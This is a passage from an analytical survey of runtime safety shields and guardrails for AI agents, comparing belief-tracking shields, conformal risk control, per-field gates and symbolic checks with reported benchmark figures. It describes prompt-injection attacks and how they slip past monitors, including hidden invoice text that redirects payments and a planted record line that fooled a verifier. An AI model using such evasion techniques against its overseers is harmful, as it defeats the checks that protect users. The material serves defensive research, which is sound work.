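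*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes the most cautious competitor, a shield that ignores all probabilities and tracks only which states are possible. It permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state with certainty, whichever of the possible states is the true one. It therefore needs a list of possible transitions but no error rates. For rules that only forbid certain states, the list may include transitions that never occur, but it must not omit any that do. Given such a list, the guarantee has no β and does not weaken as the run gets longer.

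A state with a probability of 0.0001 restricts this shield as much as one with a probability of 0.49. Engineers can hardly rule out any error by a text classifier completely, so no label would ever remove *tainted* from the possible states. Once the agent had read any file, the shield would block every outside e-mail.

Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that failed and the share that got stuck. The single-belief shield uses the measured rates without intervals. Each shield with a threshold uses the threshold that produced the fewest failures.

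| Task | States | Readings | Interval shield | Single-belief shield | Carr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 16 | 16 | 25.5%, 21.5% | 35.5%, 15.5% | 9%, 91% |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 5.5%, 80.5% | 16%, 52.5% | 1%, 99% |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | too slow | 1.5%, 0% | 1.5%, 0% |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | too slow | 0%, 84% | too slow |

These figures are for "uniform" perception, in which each run draws its error rates at random from the intervals. The researchers also searched the intervals for the rates that caused the most failures. At those rates, the interval shield failed in 27 per cent of taxiing runs and got stuck in 34.5 per cent, while the single-belief shield failed in 37.5 per cent and got stuck in 14 per cent.

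The intervals seem to prevent failures, but many of the runs that would have failed get stuck instead, as do some that would have finished. With settings chosen to finish as many taxiing runs as possible, the single-belief shield completed 63 per cent safely and the interval shield 53 per cent. In another series of taxiing tests, with the worst rates and β = 0.9, the lowest failure rates were almost equal, at 27 per cent for the interval shield and 29.5 per cent for the single-belief shield. The interval shield got stuck in 19.5 per cent of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5 per cent. The simpler single-belief shield is probably the better default unless an unsafe action is far worse than a stuck run.

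In CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did equally well. In Refuel, a shield with no memory of earlier readings finished 97 per cent of runs at its most permissive setting, with 3 per cent failures and none stuck, while the single-belief shield finished at most 62 per cent. Tracking a hidden danger better can leave a shield with no action that counts as safe enough to allow.

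Computing time also limits the method. In the taxiing task, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield. That delay would be acceptable for an office agent, but the interval shield was impractical with CartPole's 82 states. A sampled version ran on all four tasks, but it can overlook the worst beliefs and lacks the guarantee. It also got stuck in every uniform Refuel run at its lowest-failure setting.

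The office rule has only three automaton states, but a shield that also tracked which of 20 files were confidential would have to handle more than a million combinations.

### Against the conformal shield

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the one from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, which permits only what is safe for every state in a prediction set. All shields used the same controller and the same taxiing model, and their inputs came from the same trained network. These are the results under uniform perception:

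| Setting | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest failures | Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Fewest failures | Interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Fewest failures | Single-belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Most runs finished | Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Most runs finished | Interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Most runs finished | Single-belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

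Which shield did best depends on how much getting stuck matters. For an aircraft on a taxiway, stopping in 85.5 per cent of runs makes the system useless. If an office agent can stop and ask a person, many interruptions may be acceptable in exchange for a failure rate of 12.5 per cent. None of the three shields is close to acceptable for confidential data, but the underlying network is also poor.

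The conformal shield was at a disadvantage because it used only the current image, while the other two used the whole history. A version that tracked all possible states, as we described for the office agent, would be closer to the shield of Carr and colleagues. The sample is also smaller than it appears, because the paper states 200 runs for each result, but its confidence intervals for the interval and single-belief shields match 100 runs.

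More importantly, the experiment assumes that the calibration data match what the shields encounter, so it does not test the third position's main advantage, which is that its error rates should still hold if the agent visits some states more or less often.

### What an office agent would need

In the taxiing task, step 1 of the update uses a known model of the aircraft's movement. An office shield would need a similar model of which symbol is likely to come next, but which symbol comes next depends mostly on the agent.

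Suppose the classifier labels a confidential file *read_public* with a probability of at most 7.2 per cent, and a public file with a probability of at least 90 per cent. If 90 per cent of the files that the agent opens are public, a file labelled *read_public* is public with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If only 40 per cent are public, that bound falls to 89 per cent, which is below β = 0.95, so the shield blocks the next outside e-mail. The shield's belief therefore depends on the mix of files, even though the error rates do not. If the shield assumes nothing about the mix, the probability that a file is public can be anything from 0 to 1, even after a label, unless one of the label's error rates is zero. The shield can then track only which states are possible, as the shield of Carr and colleagues does.

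Engineers could estimate the average mix from the classifier's labels, as in the calculation with outside e-mails. The closest existing model for the order of events is probably the Markov chain that ProbGuard learns from recorded runs. But it describes the agent that produced those runs, and a retrained agent may behave differently. For agents that follow a fixed workflow, Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that checks the workflow's graph against a rule's automaton. The graph shows which steps can follow which but not how often, and an agent that writes its own shell commands has no such graph.

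The agent may also know more than the shield. In the experiments, the controller received only the history of readings and actions, so its choices gave no extra information about the hidden state. An office agent, however, has read the file. If it e-mails the supplier mainly after finding something valuable, the attempt to send is evidence that the file was confidential. The shield's calculation ignores this evidence, so the true risk of the e-mail can be well above the 5 per cent that β = 0.95 seems to allow.

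The error rates for each symbol must also hold however the agent phrases the action, and even a switch from typed e-mails to scripts can change them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with a similar problem by building a separate table for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its model from sample runs and then checks whether the resulting guarantees hold in a new setting. Both approaches could help with an office agent, but the agent controls the wording that affects the error rates, unlike an aircraft, which cannot control the weather.

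Finally, the update treats repeated labels for one file as independent, like the repeated digs in the gold example. With the midpoint rates from the two-state example, 0.8 and 0.3, one label of *read_public* raises the probability that the file is public from 50 to 73 per cent, and three identical labels raise it to 95 per cent. To avoid this, the shield would have to recognise the repeated file and count its label once.

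### Unknown quantities inside a proof

Other shields learn about unknown quantities during the run while keeping a formal proof of safety. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. The controller commands an acceleration u, but the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. The designers prove once, with a theorem prover, that the train is safe whenever these bounds are correct. As measurements tighten the bounds, the shield permits more actions.

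Suppose full braking commands a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. If the shield's bounds are that θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1, they guarantee a deceleration of only 0.7. A train travelling at 20 metres per second then needs 286 metres to stop. If the bounds improve to 0.95 and 0.02, the train needs only 215 metres, and the shield lets it accelerate for longer.

Each new statistical bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts this chance from a safety budget, typically one in a million for the whole run, and stops updating the bounds when the budget is too low. Two restrictions prevent the agent from cheating, even unintentionally. It may not choose which measurements to use based on their values, so it may not reword a command until the classifier gives a convenient label. It also may not reuse a measurement at a later decision.

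Unlike (βγ)ᴴ, the guarantee does not shrink as the run gets longer, because θ and φ stay the same. Once the shield has correct bounds on them, it can use those bounds at every later step without weakening the guarantee. An office shield could similarly estimate the classifier's miss rate if people supplied true labels during the run. But even with a known miss rate of exactly 2 per cent, every new confidential file would bring another 2 per cent chance of a miss.

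## Fourth position: bound the harm that gets through, not the labelling error

The fourth position is that a certificate should count the harmful actions that the shield permits, whatever labels they received. If the office classifier labels a harmless internal e-mail *read_public*, the label is wrong but causes no harm. If the agent runs the shell line that reads the payroll file and posts it to an outside server, the data are leaked, even though no symbol is right for that line. A coverage guarantee treats the first case as a failure and doesn't account for the second.

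Under this position, the people who prepare the calibration data judge whether each action would do harm and no longer have to choose its symbol.

### A budget for harm

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from the error of missing the true label to other kinds of loss. Applying the method to the office agent requires a risk score between 0 and 1 for each proposed action. One natural score is the total probability the classifier gives to the symbols the automaton forbids in its current state. The shield permits the action if the score is at most a threshold τ.

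For each calibration action i, the loss Lᵢ(τ) is 1 if the action is harmful and the threshold permits it, and 0 otherwise. Raising τ can change a loss from 0 to 1 but never back. The engineers choose a budget α and take the largest τ for which

(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 treats the next action as harmful and permitted. If the next action is exchangeable with the calibration actions, then

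P(the next action is harmful and the shield permits it) ≤ α.

Suppose the engineers have 99 calibration actions. Six of them are harmful, with scores of 0.22, 0.41, 0.58, 0.73, 0.86 and 0.94. If scores have two decimal places, the thresholds are:

| Budget α | Harmful calibration actions it may permit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.85 |
| 3% | 2 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.21 |
| below 1% | no threshold qualifies | block everything |

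The last row shows the smallest budget the method allows. Even if the shield permits no harmful calibration action, the formula gives 1/(n + 1).

For the proof, suppose the next action is already on the list, which makes n + 1 actions. Let τ′ be the largest threshold that keeps their average loss within α. The formula uses the maximum possible loss for the next action, so the threshold it selects is at most τ′. Lowering the threshold never increases the loss, so it is enough to bound the loss at τ′. This threshold does not depend on the order of the list, and by exchangeability the next action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at τ′ is therefore their average, which is at most α.

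The argument fails if a stricter threshold can do more harm. A shield might, for example, block an e-mail that would have cancelled a mistaken payment. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget. They suggest replacing each loss with its worst value over all stricter thresholds, which restores the guarantee but is useful only when the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. A monotone loss makes the choice of threshold stable when one more example joins the data, and that stability gives the guarantee. The guarantee could therefore hold for other stable procedures without a monotone loss.

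Losses between 0 and 1 are also possible. A company could count a leaked salary file as 1 and a leaked phone list as 0.1. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a budget of 10 per cent for the share of a polyp's pixels that the software missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 per cent, almost the whole budget. In other cases, the method can leave more of the budget unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the same worst case at every threshold, although the most harm the next action can do is often smaller under a strict threshold, and proposes a way to use the leftover budget.

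*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes that this guarantee, like coverage, is an average over calibration sets, so a particular set can do worse. In the example with a 3 per cent budget, if more than 5 per cent of all proposals are harmful, the true rate at the selected threshold has about a 12 per cent chance of being above 5 per cent.

The budget is also a share of all proposals, most of which are harmless. The 3 per cent threshold lets through two of the six harmful calibration actions. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, a shield that permits everything meets a budget of 0.1 per cent. Engineers can calibrate on harmful actions alone to bound the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the shield permits. But with six such actions, the lowest bound they can guarantee is 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

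A weak score does not invalidate the guarantee, but it can make the shield useless. The shell line from the start of this section has a score of 0 in the *clean* state, because the automaton forbids nothing there. If such lines are common enough in the calibration data, no threshold meets the budget and the shield must block everything. This reveals the fault in the vocabulary, which a check of label accuracy might not.

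### Phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model called the Guardian scores each proposed action, given the user's goal and the current screen. If the score is at most the threshold, CORA executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user or send the agent back to reconsider. Both models treat text on the screen as evidence and never as instructions, so a malicious pop-up cannot easily change the goal.

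With a budget of 5 per cent, the calibrated threshold executed 90 per cent of 1,075 held-out steps, and 2.4 per cent of all steps were both harmful and executed. The loss averages over all proposed steps, including those that CORA blocks, so the paper is not quite right to describe the budget as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful. If a gate blocks half of the proposals, a budget of 1 per cent allows 2 per cent of the executed actions to be harmful.

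The bound covers only the Guardian's decision. When the researchers added the Diagnostician, the share of executed steps rose to 93.3 per cent and the share of harmful executed steps rose to 5.7 per cent, above the budget. If both results come from the same 1,075 steps, the full system executed about 36 more steps than the Guardian alone, and about 35 of these were harmful. The same can happen to any shield that a person or a second model can overrule, so engineers have to include those decisions in the loss before they calibrate.

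In a separate test on 150 tasks written to provoke harm, CORA executed 80 per cent of the steps, and 4.4 per cent of all steps were both harmful and executed. For the phone agent AutoGLM without CORA, the figures were 44 and 3.6 per cent. CORA therefore let through more harm in total, although a smaller share of its executed steps was harmful (5.3 against 6.4 per cent). The calibration data came from a different source than these tasks, so the 5 per cent bound did not formally apply.

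### An average can hide a rare field

CORA gives one verdict on the whole action, but the arguments of a tool call carry very different risks. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent paying an invoice. It may take the amount from an e-mail, but hidden text in the same e-mail can redirect the payment to another account.

They therefore give each argument, or *field*, a role. A *target* field, such as a recipient or an account, determines where an action goes. A *credential* field determines whose authority it uses. A *content* field, such as the body of an e-mail, may legitimately reflect outside text. The other roles are command, selector and control. A field is *violated* if untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intent. V(r) is the probability that a field of role r is violated and the gate allows it.

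An overall budget has the same weakness as average coverage. If p(r) is the share of all fields that have role r, a budget of α guarantees only

V(r) ≤ α / p(r).

Target fields made up about 12 per cent of all fields in the tests, so an overall budget of 1 per cent allows a violation rate of about 8 per cent among them.

No method that uses only scores and overall losses can avoid this. Rahman and colleagues prove it by constructing two situations with the same scores and overall losses. In one, every violation is in a content field, and in the other, every violation is in a target field. The method cannot distinguish them, so it must behave identically in both. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 per cent for targets, it must hold the overall rate to 0.12 per cent, and it loses useful work even where nobody attacks the targets.

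They fix this by calibrating each role separately, much as engineers can calibrate coverage for each symbol. The program applies the formula to the n(r) calibration fields of each role to get that role's threshold. When a field's score is too high, the gate substitutes a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise rejects the call or asks a person.

The floor for each role is then 1/(n(r) + 1). Depending on the model, the calibration sets contained between 145 and 531 target fields, which gives floors of 0.2 to 0.7 per cent, so a 1 per cent budget is possible for targets. But the sets contained at most 22 credential fields, and sometimes none. The average floor for credentials ranged from 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 63.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

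Rahman and colleagues respond by pooling credentials with targets and commands. The pooled group has enough fields for a budget of 1 per cent, and the gate let through no violated credentials in the tests. However, the certificate covers only the group's average, so the original problem recurs within the group. For GPT-4o, credentials seem to make up roughly 3 per cent of the pooled fields, so the certificate would allow about a third of them to be violated.

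A stricter version of the method replaces the corrected average with the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. The guarantee then holds with a chosen confidence for the calibration set actually used, instead of on average over all possible sets. Certifying a 1 per cent bound for credentials with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 credentials, and all six models together supplied about 91.

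### The price in completed tasks

The main tests used AgentDojo, a set of banking, office, Slack and travel tasks in which tool replies may contain hidden instructions. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B, all well behind current ones. The researchers recorded each agent's runs once and then applied the gates to the recordings.

The hidden failures occur in practice. A gate with an overall budget of 10 per cent allowed violations in 10.5 per cent of GPT-4o's target fields, while separate thresholds allowed none. On InjecAgent, a second collection of attacks, a gate with the same budget let through only 2.9 per cent violations overall for GPT-4o-mini, but it allowed every attacked target field, while separate thresholds allowed none.

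The paper's main comparison sets a 1 per cent limit on target violations. Across the six models, separate thresholds kept these violations between 0.0 and 0.3 per cent, and the agents completed 9.4 to 14.9 per cent of their tasks. Four ways of setting a single threshold, some of which gave dangerous fields extra weight, either exceeded the limit, with up to 21.2 per cent violations, or cut completed tasks to 0.4 per cent for one model.

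These figures come from a score that measures how much a field overlaps with the attacker's goal. No deployed system could compute this score, because the text of the goal exists only in the evaluation. The same text is also used to decide which fields count as violated. The deployable score takes a field's similarity to the untrusted text and subtracts its similarity to the user's request. The chance that a violated target field scores higher than an unviolated one is 0.93 with the attacker-goal score and 0.71 with the deployable score.

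With the deployable score and a 2 per cent budget, target violations were still at most 0.2 per cent for every model. These are the averages over the six models:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if the gate rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
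| Fixed threshold on each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One conformal threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The second row has an overall budget of 10 per cent, while the targets in the last row are 1 or 2 per cent, so the stricter budget explains part of the difference in completed tasks. The fixed threshold has no certificate, but it stops nearly as many attacks and disturbs far fewer harmless fields. It is probably the better choice as long as neither the agent nor the attacks change.

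The large number of false alarms is unsurprising because an invoice's genuine account number also appears in the e-mail and not in the user's request, so the deployable score would be similar for genuine and forged numbers. The task figures are also uncertain because the recordings do not show what an agent would have done after the gate intervened.

V(r) also depends on how common attacks are, because it equals the share of fields under attack multiplied by the rate at which attacked fields get through. In these tests, 85 to 94 per cent of target fields were under attack, so V(r) was close to that rate. If attackers reached only one target field in a hundred, a gate could let every attacked field through and still meet a budget of 1 per cent. Calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this problem but raises the floor.

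Finally, the method counts every field as a separate example, although one run may contain several similar fields. This inflates n(r) and makes the certificate look stronger than it is. Each run had at most one attacked field per role, so only the count of harmless fields can be inflated. Rahman and colleagues recommend using one field per run, or treating the run as the example, but they do neither in their main results.

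### New attacks and new tools

The researchers also tested the frozen thresholds in eight conditions with new attacks or a different model. Separate thresholds stayed within the 2 per cent budget every time, with or without conformal calibration, whereas a single conformal threshold did so in only 57.5 per cent of cases. The robustness therefore came from separating the roles. Conformal calibration helped only after the researchers recalibrated with labelled data from the new condition, when compliance was 97.5 per cent with it and 89.4 per cent without.

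The results were similar for tools that were not in the calibration data. The frozen conformal thresholds for each role met the budget in all 24 combinations of a model and an unfamiliar set of tools, but they blocked or changed 42 per cent of harmless fields.

No certificate applies to a frozen threshold in a new condition. The paper proves only that the violation rate is at most the budget plus the *total variation* between the old and new data distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. With a total variation of 0.1, a 2 per cent budget gives a bound of 12 per cent. In a real deployment, nobody knows the exact total variation.

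The hardest test removed the attacker's exact wording from the text that the detector could compare. One overlap score then did worse than guessing. A fixed threshold let through violations in 4.8 per cent of all target fields on average and 60 per cent in the worst case. Recalibrating for each role cut violations to 0.04 per cent, but the gate then interfered with 84 per cent of harmless fields. An attacker who picked the least detectable of several successful prompts also failed against the separate thresholds, though the study excluded attackers who optimise a prompt against the model's internals.

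The test with wrong role labels is perhaps the most relevant to a shield over free text. Target violations rose to 1.9 per cent when 10 per cent of the roles were wrong, and to 4.5 per cent when 30 per cent were wrong. In a structured tool call, ordinary code can usually read the role from the argument's name. But a shell script has no field called "recipient", so a classifier would have to find the target first, and its errors would affect the certificate again.

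### From single actions to sequences

The shield gains a bound on the harm from single permitted actions, whether the harm comes from bad labels or bad vocabulary. But the office rule is about sequences of actions. If people judge each action on its own, they will label both reading the payroll file and e-mailing a supplier as harmless, so every loss is 0 and the calibrated threshold permits everything. CORA's labels judge actions in this way, because annotators saw only the current step and the designers chose tasks in which the harm was visible in that step.

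The people who judge the office agent's e-mails therefore need to know what the agent has read. The score must also use this information, because an e-mail to a supplier after a missed confidential read scores 0, like any legitimate one.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many harmless e-mails a gate must block because of such blindness. If a share p of otherwise identical-looking e-mails is harmful, the gate has to stop at least a share 1 − α/p of the harmless ones to hold leaks to α. For example, if 20 per cent of the e-mails follow an unnoticed confidential read and α is 1 per cent, the gate must block 95 per cent of the legitimate e-mails. A score that combined uncertainty about earlier reads with uncertainty about the e-mail itself would do better.

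Even with good scores, the risks of single actions add up over a run, as labelling errors do. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) place the risk of a run between the risk of its riskiest step and the sum of the risks of all its steps. To keep that sum to 10 per cent over 100 actions, engineers need to limit the risk to 0.001 per action, which requires at least 999 calibration actions.

Yu and colleagues show that a per-step harm rate can be misleading. They replayed 984 recorded AgentDojo runs for each of two models. One gate limited a harm rate in which each run with harm counted as 1 divided by the number of permitted actions. The rate stayed within budget, but in three of the four settings they report, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no gate (13.3 per cent in two settings and 22.5 per cent in the third).

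The next step is to calibrate on whole runs, as both papers do, so that each run counts as one example. In Yu and colleagues' gate, the first rejection ends the run. A looser threshold can therefore only make the run longer, so the loss grows with the threshold, as the proof requires. An ordinary shield blocks an action and lets the agent continue, so the agent may then try something it would not otherwise have done. Recordings made without the shield cannot be used to measure how much harm those later actions do.

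## Fifth position: do not rest the guarantee on an error rate

The first four positions all rely on a measured error rate, which may no longer hold after the agent is retrained or under attack. A company that cannot tolerate a single leak also gains little from knowing that leaks are rare. Defenders of the fifth position therefore accept a guarantee only if it holds for every action it covers. One way to get such a guarantee is to take symbols only from facts that ordinary code can check. Another is to prove that the classifier cannot make certain mistakes.

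### Symbols that ordinary code can decide

An airline's AI agent must not cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. The airline can put this rule in the prompt and hope that the model follows it, or it can have the cancellation tool look up the flight and refuse. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls the tool's check a *symbolic guardrail* and measures how many written rules such checks could enforce.

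They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents. Of these, 85 per cent had no rule precise enough to check, either because they had no rules or because their rules relied on undefined words such as "unsafe". Only five had precise rules for all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. The researchers took two of these policies, had language models write a third for a medical records assistant, and went through the rules one by one.

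| Agent | Rules that code can enforce | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Code can enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74 per cent. For 88 of these, a simple check is enough, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on the ticket. The other five, all medical, need a record of earlier events or of where information has flowed. The office rule would also need such a record.

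The last three columns come from runs with GPT-5, and the violations are only of rules that code can enforce. With the guardrails they fell to zero by construction, since the same code that detects a forbidden call also blocks it. This includes a set of medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent, where 62 per cent of runs without guardrails had a violation. The more informative result is that the agents did not complete fewer tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message after a blocked call helps the agent find a permitted way to finish. (The gain in customer service was too small to distinguish from chance.)

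The 74 per cent is a share of the rules in three unusually precise policies for narrow agents. An agent with a shell, like the one in the office, can do the same thing in countless ways, and the review found no benchmark with precise general rules for such an agent.

### What 100 per cent conformance counts

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces rules about the order of events. For example, the agent must identify the customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C records every tool call with its arguments and result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record, translates the record and the rules into a logical formula, and has a solver check whether some continuation of the run would still satisfy the rules. If none would, the model must generate a different call.

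The paper proves that every call that passes this check keeps the run compliant. The theorem relies on functions that the tools' developers write to look up facts, such as the owner of an order. It also assumes that no other process changes those facts in the meantime.

Agent-C's reported conformance on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, is 100 per cent for every model tested. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93 per cent of the retail tasks and 70 per cent of the airline tasks. It conformed in only four of 17 retail scenarios where the user wanted something forbidden.

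Conformance means the recorded tool calls satisfy the rules as the researchers encoded them. An agent that refused every request would usually conform, so the share of completed tasks also matters. This share rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 77 to 80 per cent in retail and from 42 to 44 per cent for the airline. For the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, it rose from 26 to 53 per cent in retail. DynaGuard, a language-model judge, cut it to 10 per cent and still let violations through in 23 per cent of runs.

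The 100 per cent figure also depends on the agent correctly judging whether the user has consented, which the figure does not measure. Some actions require the user's consent, and the researchers added a tool called *action_confirmed* only to record it. The agent calls this tool itself, so its language model acts as the classifier for *approval_given*, with an unknown error rate. If the model mistakes a vague reply for approval, the action passes and the run counts as compliant. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by having code ask the user for confirmation, so the model cannot decide what counts as approval.

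### Whether the record can be trusted

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well such rules work on published recordings of attacks on agents. They checked the recordings with MonPoly, an established program that checks a sequence of events against temporal rules. No agent ran during the test, so the results show which runs MonPoly would flag, but not how an agent would react to a block. Five general rules require prior approval for risky actions: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out and changing a setting.

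The rules flagged 72 per cent of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which harmless-looking steps add up to harm. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, they flagged 70 per cent of the successful attacks but also 29 per cent of the 123 harmless runs. These false alarms occur largely because the recordings lack user approvals. Each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve a payment, and the rule against unapproved payments flags every one. In τ-bench, the user answers the agent's proposals, and 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs contain a permission before the agent changes anything. But these permissions are ordinary text, so a program would first have to recognise them.

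A rule that uses more of the record does better. In the banking tasks, the attacker's account number appears only in the text of a message, whereas a regular supplier's also appears in earlier transactions. When MonPoly flagged only payments to accounts that did not appear in earlier transactions, the share of harmless runs it flagged fell from 44 to 24 per cent, and the share of successful attacks it detected fell from 79 to 70 per cent.

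Kekatos and colleagues then attacked the record. They planted one line, formatted like an entry in the account data, that named the attacker's account. This cleared 94 per cent of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. They repaired the rule by trusting an account number only if it came back in answer to a lookup that the agent had made. With this condition, the planted line cleared no runs, and the other results did not change. An attacker who controls the database behind the lookup could still succeed. The two versions of the rule give identical results on recordings without a planted line, so a test without an attacker cannot reveal the original rule's weakness.

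Ordinary code can also assign the wrong symbol. The study's code sorts tools into risky classes by keywords in their names, and it agreed with a person's choice for 87 per cent of 54 tool names. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, matched unrelated tools for the chat program Slack. Errors like this are easier to deal with than a classifier's, because the list of tools is finite and a person can check each entry once.

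### Rules about meaning

None of this lets the shield determine whether an unmarked spreadsheet is confidential or a report to a client is misleading. Kekatos and colleagues also tried their five rules on R-Judge, a set of agent records in which the harm mostly lies in the content, such as unsafe advice or false information. The rules flagged 24 per cent of the unsafe records and 16 per cent of the safe ones. Similarly, the rules that Hong and colleagues could not turn into code concern the agent's tone, invented information, or whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

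Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A company could likewise define a confidential file as any file in a certain folder. The symbol is then always correct under the new definition, but if somebody saves the payroll in the wrong folder, the agent may mail it out. The company has moved the labelling error from the classifier to its filing system, where it no longer counts as an error in the proof. Treating every file outside a public folder as confidential would prevent this leak, but the agent could then rarely write to anyone outside the company.

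### A worst-case proof about the classifier

The second way to avoid an error rate is to keep the classifier and prove something about all of its inputs. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try this with classifiers that flag toxic text. A proof about the texts themselves is out of reach, because nobody has a formal description of all toxic texts and existing methods give useless bounds for networks of this depth. The researchers therefore examine only the last layer. By that point the network has turned the text into a list of d numbers, x, and the score is

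f(x) = σ(w·x + b).

Here w and b are constants learned in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through the network and drew a box around the resulting points, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each dimension i. (They first rotate the axes to make the box fit more tightly, which does not affect the scores.) Since σ always rises, the lowest score in the box belongs to the point with the lowest value of w·x + b. Each dimension contributes separately to this value, so the minimum is at a corner:

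z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, including all those that nobody has tested.

Suppose there are two dimensions, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 0 to 1 in the second. The worst corner is (1, 1), where z is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5 the proof succeeds. If the box starts at 0 in the first dimension instead, the worst corner scores 0.38 and the proof fails.

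The proof failed for all three classifiers the researchers trained, which were based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It also failed when they replaced the single box with several smaller ones around clusters of points. These failures are not very surprising, because some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.07, and a box that contains a missed example can never pass. Ordinary testing would also have found those texts, but its results depend on which texts one tests, since the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in a separate test.

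Even a successful proof would cover only the points in the box, and nothing guarantees that every toxic text falls inside it. The single box for the Llama classifier contained just 23 per cent of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back when drawing it, so a proof would not have covered the other 77 per cent. Kinds of harm that are missing from the examples have no box. A failed proof is hard to interpret, because there is no way to turn the failing point back into text, and perhaps no text leads to it. For the office agent, the box would have to contain every confidential file, including those that nobody has written yet.

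Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated that 90 per cent of the probability lies above the threshold for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's figure to 100 per cent, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. These figures are again error rates, and they are correct only if new toxic texts follow the fitted distributions.

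### Errors that the system can absorb

A controller does not always need correct readings. One example comes from Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a magazine article: if a speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, apply this idea to neural networks that process camera images. A *perception contract* M gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of permitted readings. It has to meet two conditions:

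- in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's reading is in M(x)
- whichever reading from M(x) the controller receives, the system stays within its safe states

Unlike a conformal prediction set, a contract has to hold every time, but only in the environments it covers. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract over a chosen part of the possible environments, which might include daylight and exclude fog. Li, Ji and colleagues use a related kind of contract to find the conditions, such as lighting, under which an aircraft can land safely using a camera.

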